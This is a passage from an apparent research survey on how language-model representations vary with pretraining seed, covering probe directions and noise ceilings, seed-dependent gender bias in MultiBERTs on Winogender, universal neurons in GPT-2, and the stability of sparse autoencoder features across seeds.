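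Other properties were much more consistent between seeds, including probe performance and the average depth of the layers that the probes relied on. Probe scores for parts of speech and topic reached over 90% of their final values within about 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of training. Syntactic tasks settled around the middle layers, while sentiment and inference between sentences moved towards the later ones.

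Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured angles between the subspaces for different tasks, and found that parts of speech and syntactic dependencies have very similar subspaces. Reordering or rotating a copy's coordinates doesn't change the angles between its subspaces, so one could compare these angles across seeds to test whether copies arrange their concepts alike, without fitting a map between them.

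### Fifty runs of Pythia

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to the 50 PolyPythias runs, whose models have 14 to 410 million weights. They used seven of the nine tasks, leaving out question answering and inference between sentences. Besides the probes' scores, they measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels together with the probe. A shorter codelength means a simpler probe can extract the information.

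Both measures improved at similar points in training across seeds, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The curves were also similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for probe scores and 0.98 for codelength. The phases of learning resembled those in BERT, although Pythia, unlike BERT, predicts each word using only the text before it.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence is that linguistic information becomes readable at the same point in training and to the same degree in each run. The angles they report, which fall to about 20° by the end of training, compare successive snapshots of the same run, so they show that directions stabilize within each run but not that they match between runs.

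Similar probe scores don't imply identical behaviour either. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten largest models, seeds 3 and 4, also had spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. A few runs can go wrong even when most seeds behave alike, which is a reason to report each copy separately.

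### The noise ceiling

Within one model, probes fitted to different examples differ, which limits how similar probes from two copies can look. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured the reliability of sentiment directions in four recent language models. Their English data had pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics. They repeatedly divided 15 of the topics into two groups, fitted a direction to each group and computed the cosine between the two directions. The table gives the results for the last token of each message, along with the accuracy of a probe trained at the same layer on the other ten topics.

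| Model | Cosine, mean differences | Cosine, probe weights | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 98% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.88 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99% |
| AfroLlama | 0.74 | 0.48 | 97% |

In Gemma 4 12B, a probe can classify almost perfectly, yet two probes fitted to different topics have a cosine of only 0.40. A cosine of 0.40 between probes from two aligned copies of BERT would therefore not show that the copies represent sentiment differently.

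We can estimate the ceiling by treating each fitted direction as a true direction of squared length s² plus independent noise of squared length n². The cosine between two half-sample fits is then about

r = s² / (s² + n²).

Using all the examples halves the noise, so the expected cosine between two full-sample fits rises to

g(r) = s² / (s² + n²/2) = 2r / (1 + r).

The function g(r) is the Spearman–Brown correction. For copies A and B with the same true direction after alignment, the expected cosine, or ceiling, is √(g(r_A) g(r_B)). If r is 0.40 in both, the ceiling is 0.57, so an observed cosine of 0.50 would be 88% of the maximum. Neuroscientists use a related formula to compare models with noisy brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives that ceiling as √g(r), because only the recordings are noisy.

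The formula can fail if the noise isn't independent. Said and colleagues compared directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts translated into English and back, and all 15 cosines exceeded the estimated ceiling. Two BERT copies tested on the same sentences could also share errors. To avoid this, we can fit the direction on one half of the sentences in copy A and on the other half in copy B, then compare the aligned cosine between these two directions with the cosine between directions from the two halves within each copy.

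With more data, refitted directions can agree more closely. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove for several kinds of classifier that the variance of a fitted direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn comparison examples. Their experiments, which include a BERT sentiment classifier, show the same pattern. The mean difference gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computing. However, they kept the concept examples fixed, so their figures exclude variation from choosing different ones.

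Hao and Linzen fitted their probes on 4,000 states, compared with about 60 in each half of Said and colleagues' data, so their ceiling is probably much higher. They also repeated the fitting five times. The angles between those five subspaces within each copy would directly estimate the noise, and the aligned angles between copies could be compared with that estimate.

The angles of over 80° in *Subspace Chronicles* are more likely to come mostly from the lack of alignment between seeds than from noise. Probes on successive late snapshots differed by only 5–20°, even though the model had changed in between. Those probes learned from the same labelled examples, however, and new examples would add some disagreement.

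### When different weights give the same answers

A low cosine can also come from differences in weights that hardly affect the probes' outputs. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their outputs have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses this idea to define a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the hidden states:

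cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a model with 8,192-dimensional hidden states, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes worked on another type of data, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

For two BERT copies, the weighted cosine is the correlation between their probes' outputs on the same tokens. But any two accurate probes for number will have correlated outputs, because both separate singular from plural. Computing the correlation separately for singular and plural words would show whether the probes also agree on which words look more or less plural.

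## How gender bias varies with the pretraining seed

Hao and Linzen's averages suggest that the MultiBERTs use grammatical number in much the same way. Gender bias, however, varies widely in the results Sellam and colleagues published for each copy. Among copies that resolve pronouns about equally well, the association between gender and occupation ranges from almost none to strong. Every copy could therefore contain gender information while its effect on behaviour differs, but the experiments don't show whether the direction for gender differs too.

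### The Winogender test

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of test sentences for this task. Each sentence contains a person identified by occupation, a second person, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The taxpayer met with the accountant because she needed help with a tax return", "she" is the taxpayer, but if we change "needed help" to "could help", "she" is the accountant. Changing "she" to "he" should make no difference in either case.

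The set has 120 templates for 60 occupations. *WinoPron* (2024) counts 89 templates with a subject pronoun such as "she" and only 4 with an object pronoun such as "her", so the results are mainly about "he" and "she".

Sellam and colleagues used a set-up similar to the one in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020). They kept the weights of each copy of BERT fixed and trained a small two-layer network on top. This network takes BERT's vectors for a pronoun and a possible referent and predicts whether one refers to the other. They trained it on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts, and not on Winogender.

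The bias measure first scores each of 60 occupations by how much more readily the system links it to "she" than to "he". It then correlates these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A correlation (r) of 0 means that the scores have no linear relation to the percentages, and 1 means that the scores rise with the percentages in an exact straight line.

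The correlation r measures how closely the preferences follow the statistics, not how large the preferences are. Halving all 60 scores would leave r unchanged, so a copy with an r of 0.7 is not necessarily seven times as biased as one with an r of 0.1.

Accuracy on Winogender was 62.6 ± 1.2% across the 25 copies, but r ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Webster and colleagues had earlier found values of 0.28 to 0.50 for the public versions of BERT-base, BERT-large and two sizes of a related model, ALBERT. No one could have predicted from the original BERT-base's score of 0.43 that another seed could score 0.1. The 25 copies covered a wider range than the four public models even though they share the same design and training text, though we would expect some of that difference because there are more of them.

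### Evidence that pretraining causes the spread

Training the small network also involves chance, so Sellam and colleagues trained five of them on each copy and averaged the five correlations. The averages varied by ±0.11 between copies. They then drew random groups of five from all the runs, regardless of pretraining seed. The averages of these groups varied by ±0.05, which is about how much the copies' averages would have varied if the pretraining seed didn't matter.

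If these figures are standard deviations, ±0.05 for groups of five independent runs implies about ±0.11 for single runs, because averaging five runs divides the standard deviation by √5. The averages for the copies vary as much as single runs do, which leaves little variation among networks trained on the same copy. The figures are rounded, so the exact amount is uncertain.

As a further check, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 networks on each of five copies of BERT. The average r was 0.368 for seed 0 and 0.571 for seed 1, a difference of 0.203 (p = 0.009). With this many runs, seeds 0, 2, 3 and 4 were closer together than they had first appeared, while seed 1 still stood out. Five seeds form ten pairs, so the p-value is too low if this pair was chosen because of its large difference.

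A similar pattern appears in larger models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained five copies of BERT-large and fine-tuned each one 20 times on OntoNotes. Accuracy on OntoNotes stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but r on the Winogender templates ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The rank correlation between accuracy and bias was only 0.08, so choosing the most accurate model would not reliably select a more or less biased one.

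Models from the same pretraining seed tended to have similar bias. The ratio of variance between seeds to variance within them (the F statistic) was 7.91. With 20 runs per seed, this implies that the pretraining seed accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and fine-tuning for the rest. The seed's share was probably larger in the MultiBERTs experiment because BERT was frozen there, so less could change after pretraining.

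### Resampling seeds and occupations together

Differences between seeds make it harder to tell whether a method for reducing bias works. Sellam and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps gendered pronouns in the pretraining text to weaken their association with occupations. Their result could depend on the particular seeds they trained and the particular occupations in Winogender. The Multi-Bootstrap, the statistical method released with the MultiBERTs, accounts for both sources of variation.

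Suppose that we apply such a method to two copies and measure the change in bias on two occupations:

| | Occupation A | Occupation B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | −9 | −3 |
| Copy 2 | −5 | +1 |

The average change is −4. To see how far chance could move this average, we do the following:

1. Draw two copies at random with replacement, so the same copy can come up twice.
2. Draw two occupations in the same way.
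3. Average the results for the drawn copies on the drawn occupations.
4. Repeat, and count how often the average is above zero.

Only one of the 16 equally likely draws gives a positive average, the one with copy 2 twice and occupation B twice, so p is 1/16, or about 0.06. If we resample only the copies and always keep both occupations, the average is −6, −4 or −2, so p is 0. Resampling only the occupations also gives a p of 0. Each shortcut ignores one of the two sources of uncertainty and makes the result look more certain than it is.

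The real analysis used 25 seeds, 60 occupations and 1,000 draws, and recalculated r for each draw. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for measures that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. They expect it to work also for measures that aren't, such as correlations.

In the first comparison, each of the 25 copies was trained for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. Every draw could then include a copy's versions from before and after this training, which removes the differences in bias that the copies started with. The average r fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy barely changed. But r still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 across the treated copies, which overlaps with the original range. A researcher who compared one treated copy with an untreated copy from another seed could therefore have found that the method increased bias.

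In the second comparison, they pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from the start and compared them with the 25 treated copies. These models have no natural partners, so the method draws the seeds for each group separately. The new models had a slightly lower average r, but the strength of the evidence depends on what is resampled:

| Resampled | Change in r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
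| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

The p-value of 0.005 applies only to whether new seeds would show the same difference on these 60 occupations. It is misleading as evidence about gender bias in general, because another list of occupations could give a different result. If the errors are roughly normal, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 from the seeds, 0.04 from the occupations and 0.06 from both together. With 25 copies in each group, the choice of occupations therefore adds more uncertainty than the choice of seeds.

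An experiment on a concept direction would likewise need to resample both the seeds and the test sentences.

### Bias towards individual professions

Two copies with the same r can still differ in their bias on particular occupations. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared five MultiBERTs runs on 923 professions. They masked the first word of sentences such as "She is a plumber" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". This ratio comes from BERT's own predictions, so it isn't affected by randomness in training a separate coreference network.

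They averaged each profession's ratio over snapshots from the second half of pretraining, then correlated these averages between runs. The correlations were about 0.60, and all were above 0.40. A correlation of 0.60 means that one run's scores account for only about 36% of the variation in another's, so the bias score for "plumber" in one run is a poor guide to its score in another.

Using raw ratios may distort this figure. A profession with a ratio of 20 affects the correlation far more than one with a ratio of 1/20, although the two are equally biased in opposite directions. Their logarithms would be equally far from zero. Tang and Jiang also warn that scores from such templates don't directly predict bias in applications.

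Broader measures of gender bias can vary less between seeds. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained five BERT-base models from different seeds and measured how often each preferred a stereotypical sentence to an anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50% is neutral. The models averaged 59.1 ± 0.7% on the gender items in the StereoSet dataset and 58.2 ± 2.5% on those in CrowS-Pairs. They may therefore have a similar overall preference for gender stereotypes but differ on individual items.

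Aribandi and colleagues also tested the hidden states directly with Sentence Encoder Association Tests (SEATs). These use the angles between hidden states to check whether one group of words is closer than another to a set of attributes. On some tests, models pretrained with two different seeds gave opposite results, even though they performed almost equally well after fine-tuning.

A change of coordinates can't explain this, because it leaves the angles between states within a copy the same. So copies from different seeds must arrange at least some of these states differently relative to one another. But the tests are weak evidence about a gender direction, because they also cover subjects other than gender and their results often changed when Aribandi and colleagues used the hidden states of individual words instead of the CLS token.

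### How to estimate a gender direction in BERT

In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) estimated a gender direction at each layer of one BERT-base model. They wrote two versions of a text that differed only in 11 pairs of words, such as "queen" and "king". At each position, they subtracted the hidden state in one version from the hidden state in the other. The subtraction cancels much of what the versions share, such as word position. They used the first principal component of these differences as the gender direction.

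The direction was tested by projecting other words onto it and choosing the threshold that best separated female words from male ones. The threshold also worked well on 999 test words at every layer. The second principal component did about as well in the middle layers, so gender information isn't confined to the first component.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, used a readout direction instead. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and fitted a linear support vector machine probe to the last-layer states of gendered words. They tested the probe only on words excluded from its training data, and its accuracy levelled off at just above 92%. The best single coordinate reached 77%, but removing it hardly affected the full probe, so the direction uses many coordinates.

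Klein and colleagues then projected professions in short sentences onto this direction. In the Dutch version of "The man is a plumber", the state for "plumber" should fall on the male side, and in "The woman is a plumber" on the female side. It fell on the correct side in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences but only 43.7% of anti-stereotypical ones. The model distinguishes gendered words, but it often places a profession according to the stereotype even when the sentence states the person's gender.

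*Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) uses a third method, INLP, to find 100 gender directions for each language. It then tests how much of the English gender subspace remains after removing the French one. The same test could compare two copies of BERT, but only after an alignment map puts them in the same coordinates.

### Why different bias does not imply a different direction

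None of the behavioural results show that the gender direction moved between copies. Bias also depends on where each profession lies along the direction. Suppose that women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the workers in three occupations, and that two copies have exactly the same gender direction, with "he" at −5 and "she" at 5. The occupations have these positions along it:

| Women in occupation | Copy A | Copy B |
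|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

If a system's bias follows these positions, r is 1 for copy A and 0 for copy B, even though the gender direction is identical in both and a probe for "he" and "she" works equally well. r could also differ because the coreference network relies more on gender in one copy and more on other clues in another. Conversely, two copies could have the same r but very different gender directions.

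We could test the gender direction itself by fitting it in two copies and comparing the angle between the two directions, after alignment, with the noise ceiling. We could also check whether one copy's aligned direction changes the other copy's choice between "he" and "she" as much as that copy's own direction does. None of the gender studies described here makes either comparison between MultiBERTs copies.

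### Why number might be steadier than gender

Research on which predictions agree across seeds suggests why grammatical number might vary less than gender bias. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each of five sizes. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

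KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to word w. It is 0 when the models agree exactly.

Agreement across seeds was highest for frequent words and function words, such as "the", "of" and personal pronouns, and lower for nouns, adjectives and rare words. For rare words, agreement was even lower after training than before. Among verbs, agreement was higher for third-person singular present forms, which include "is", than for participles.

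Word frequency alone can't explain a difference between number and gender. It fits the results for number, since "is" and "are" are both very common, but "he" and "she" are common too, and pronouns were among the steadiest words.

How far the context determines the word may explain the difference better. Fehlauer and colleagues found strong agreement on words that the trained models could predict with near certainty, and less agreement on all others. In "The keys [is/are] on the table", grammar allows only "are". If one copy gives it a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.98, the KL divergence is only 0.003. Nothing in "He is a plumber" requires "he", so copies can reasonably give it different probabilities. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.6, the divergence is 0.23. Pretraining penalises every copy for getting "are" wrong, but it gives much weaker guidance on how strongly to associate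 plumbers with men.

The training text also contains fewer examples linking each profession to gender than examples of subject–verb agreement, which could make the gender associations more sensitive to the order of the text. Tang and Jiang found evidence against this. Bias scores kept fluctuating late in pretraining, but the fluctuations had almost no correlation with how often a profession occurs in books. However, they measured changes within a run, and differences between seeds could follow another pattern.

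Fehlauer and colleagues saw the same late phases in the MultiBERTs, where seeds diverged sharply and then slowly reconverged, but they broke the results down by type of word only for Pythia. It is also not yet clear that number is steadier than gender, because Hao and Linzen's averages over all 25 copies can't be compared directly with the Winogender correlations for each copy. For each copy, a fair comparison would fit both directions, reverse each one, and record how much the choices between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she" change.

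## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features that recur across seeds

Researchers chose number and gender in advance, so tests of these concepts can't reveal a recurring feature that nobody thought to look for. Neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come without labels, so researchers can count how many from one copy reappear in another. In GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, about 1–5% of neurons reappear. SAE counts are harder to interpret because training an SAE also involves a random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can share fewer than half of their features, so a missing feature doesn't by itself show that two copies differ.

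### Matching by activation or by vector

A feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly the feature is present at a given token. To match features by activation, we run the same text through both copies and look for pairs whose activations rise and fall together.

In the quarter-turn example, suppose the first copy has a plural feature whose activation is the second number minus 2, or zero if that is negative. Its activations for "dog", "car", "dogs" and "cars" are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second copy has the same information in its first number with the sign reversed, so its plural feature uses the direction (−1, 0) instead of (0, 1). Its activations are also 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two features' activations therefore have a correlation of 1, although their directions have a cosine of 0.

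The other method compares the features' dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. This works directly when both SAEs are trained on the same model's hidden states, but comparing SAEs from different copies first requires a map that aligns the copies' hidden states. Applying one copy's SAE to another also requires alignment, since McCann found that one Pythia seed's SAE failed on another seed until a rotation was applied.

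A low correlation between features in two models may reflect the kind of feature as well as a difference between the models. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares SAE features in Transformers with those in Mamba, a different type of language model, and finds that the correlations depend partly on how semantically complex a feature is. After correcting for this, it concludes that most features are similar in both.

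### Universal neurons in GPT-2

A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers in a layer's feed-forward network, computed by applying a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the hidden state. BERT-base has 3,072 neurons in each layer. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, we can reorder the neurons without changing the model's outputs, but we can't generally rotate them. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an individual neuron recurs across seeds.

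Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. The excess correlation of neuron i is

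ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

For example, a neuron whose best correlation is 0.8 with single neurons and 0.2 with random mixtures of neurons has an excess correlation of 0.6. The subtraction tests whether the match depends on individual neurons or would appear equally well in any other set of axes.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. About 1.3% of neurons met this threshold in GPT2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, and 4.2% did in GPT2-small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had one in all of them. Among universal neurons, the best correlations in the most and least similar models differed by only 0.105 on average.

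Many of the universal neurons have a clear interpretation. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text or the topic. Some respond to grammatical features, including plurals and verb forms, so at least some individual neurons for grammatical number recur across seeds.

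*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal at three points in training, for three thresholds of excess correlation.

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
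| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The choice of threshold matters much more than the stage of training. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled, so "1–5%" applies to only one cut-off. The two groups also counted differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess correlation over four other models, while Nandan and colleagues compared neurons with one model at a time and averaged the resulting percentages.

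Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point measured, and over 90% in the last two layers. Ren and colleagues found that BERT's later layers differed most between copies. This is compatible with the first result, which measures how long individual neurons stay matched rather than how closely whole layers match.

Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed GPT-2's predictions substantially, while removing all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result would mean that GPT-2 works almost as well without about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. Gurnee and colleagues report that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them should have a large effect whether or not they recur. A better control would remove the same number of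 non-universal neurons with similarly large weights.

A concept can be spread over many neurons, and two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds can spread it differently while both have a good readout direction for it. So these results don't imply that 95% of what GPT-2 represents is specific to one seed. The same may be true of BERT, but the figures could differ because its training task is different. The test needs no alignment map, so it would be simple to run on the 25 MultiBERTs.

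### How much two SAEs on the same model disagree

An SAE can represent a concept as one feature even if the concept is spread over many neurons. The most common recent type is the Top-K SAE, which computes

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d.

Each row of the encoder E gives one feature a score for the hidden state x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder D is a feature's dictionary vector, and the SAE sums these vectors, weighted by the scores. The vectors e and d are learned offsets. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

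Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same states about equally well, and the SAE's random starting weights affect which one it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measured this by training SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, using the same model and the same text in the same order. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoders and once on the decoders. A feature counted as shared only if both runs chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

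For one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. For a layer of Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%, lower than the 53% EleutherAI reported elsewhere for the same model. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. The way this share declined as SAEs were added suggested that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

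Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately where the feature was active. Features found in more of the SAEs tended to have more accurate descriptions, so a clear meaning is a sign that a feature will recur, but not a reliable one.

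An SAE's design and training strongly affect how consistently its features recur across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more active features, and more overlap with longer training. SAEs that kept activations sparse with a penalty were more consistent than those that used a fixed k. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on large weights to Top-K SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate of steering with a feature rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

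But the 35% refers only to features that survived the penalty. In the setting used for steering, the penalty left 1,699 of the 16,384 features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement comes from the smaller dictionary. They could have tested this by training a small SAE without the penalty. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that consistency across training runs should be a main goal when researchers develop SAEs.

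SAEs can also learn similar features because they start from the same weights, as may have happened in McCann's study. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why another group could match features well between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. A comparison of features between two BERT copies would therefore need SAEs with different starting weights.

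### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

When a feature from one SAE does not reappear in another, the second SAE may have missed that part of the hidden-state space or divided it differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using 96 Top-K SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

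They measured how often each feature in one SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in the other 95 SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Of the features, 52.2% were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Training on ten times as much text reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

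The figures from the three studies are not directly comparable:

| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Match requires | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, with penalty | Pythia-70M | 16,384, most of them inactive | Encoder and decoder | about 35% of survivors |
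| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder only | 75% on average |

The variation is too large for a result from another model to serve as the baseline for BERT. The baseline has to come from SAEs trained on BERT with the same recipe as the SAEs used to compare copies.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to offset this difference in frequency, but removing the unstable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions less. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Descriptions of syntactic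 roles were also more common among stable features. If BERT's SAEs behave the same way, a feature for subject number should be more likely to recur than one for a particular word ending.

A control with an untrained GPT-2 shows that this stability depends on what the model has learned. SAEs trained on its hidden states had very few stable features, yet automatic descriptions of their features could still score well.

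A feature can be unstable even though the information is reproducible. When several true features lie in the same plane, many sets of vectors can describe that plane, and different SAEs may learn different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, though the SAEs still found roughly the right subspace.

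GPT-2's unstable features have a similar structure, but the subspace is much larger than a plane. Measured by effective rank, their dictionary vectors occupy 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap heavily, so overlap alone is weak evidence that different SAEs share a subspace. Stronger evidence is that the directions in which one SAE's unstable dictionary vectors vary most account for a second SAE's unstable vectors nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions do. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from one SAE's dictionary vectors worked almost as well on another's.

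Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature, but it is a reason to compare subspaces as well as single features in BERT. Hao and Linzen used up to eight directions to reverse subject number, so two SAEs could divide number information into different features even if both were trained on the same copy of BERT. The principal angles between the groups of features would then be more informative than the cosine of any one pair.

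### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have similar dictionary vectors but be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature found by one SAE, separately removed its best match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

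Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random dictionary vectors, or when Li shuffled the matches. The procedure assigns every feature a partner, so some of the pairs that failed were poor matches to begin with.

Li also derives a formula for the mismatch at the layer where the features are removed. Let c be the cosine of the dictionary vectors, ρ the cosine of the two lists of activations, and q the size of the second list relative to the first. Then

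layer error = 1 + q² − 2qcρ.

If c and ρ are both 0.9 and q is 1, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.62 = 0.38, which is above the limit of 0.25 even though both similarities are high. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when q = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can stay within the limit only if cρ is at least 0.87. In each setting, checking whether the layer error was within the limit correctly predicted the output test result for at least 98.7% of pairs. The check needs less computation than the output test and is a good guide to its result, at least in these image models.

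A feature that recurs across seeds may not matter for a particular task. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained joint dictionaries on a language model and a version fine-tuned for mathematics. Some features specific to one version recurred across seeds, but removing them had no more specific effect on the mathematics task than removing random features of the same size.

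### One dictionary for two copies

Training a single dictionary on both models avoids the need to match two dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for several image models, and *SharedSAE* (2026) does it for four families of language models. *SharedSAE* also extends its dictionary to a model left out of the original training. Fitting only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets gave 94–96% of the explained variance of an SAE trained for that model alone.

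Váradi and Kmetty (2026) apply a joint dictionary to BERT. They use five pairs of models with different seeds and three datasets, and compare their method with aligning the models after the SAEs have been trained. In outline, a design of this kind works as follows:

1. Fit a Procrustes rotation from the first model's hidden states to the second's.
2. Train one Top-K SAE on the rotated states and the second model's states together, so that each feature has the same encoder row and dictionary vector for both.
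3. On new text, correlate each feature's activations in the two models, and count it as shared if the correlation passes a threshold.

If the best map between two copies of BERT is not close to a rotation, this design will undercount shared features.

A joint SAE should find more shared features than two separate ones, even if the models are equally similar in both cases. Separate SAEs differ because of their own seeds as well as the models' seeds, and training a joint SAE removes the differences caused by the SAE seeds. Finding more shared features with a joint SAE therefore doesn't show that separate SAEs had hidden a difference or similarity between the models.

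Joint training also favours shared features, because a dictionary of limited size can reconstruct more by using one feature for a concept in both models than by using a separate one for each. Li notes that a shared code aligns the models' concepts by construction. Controls can show how much of the result comes from this bias. Few features should be shared if one model is replaced with an untrained copy, and none should be specific to either side if the same model is used twice. Fujisawa and Kondo confirmed the same-model result in all 12 of their joint dictionaries.

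Váradi and Kmetty's threshold for a shared feature is a correlation of 0.70, so one model's activations account for at least 49% of the variance in the other's. In Li's formula, a joint dictionary makes c equal to 1, and ρ is close to the correlation for a feature that is rarely active. At ρ = 0.70, the layer error is at least 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, twice Li's limit. A feature can therefore count as shared even though removing it would change the two models' hidden states quite differently.

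The result from the five pairs can count as evidence that features recur across pretraining seeds only if each of the ten models was pretrained from its own seed, so that features matching after rotation arose independently. If the models were only fine-tuned with different seeds, they all inherited their features and coordinates from the same original BERT, and a high share of matches would be unsurprising.

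### Separating the two seeds in BERT

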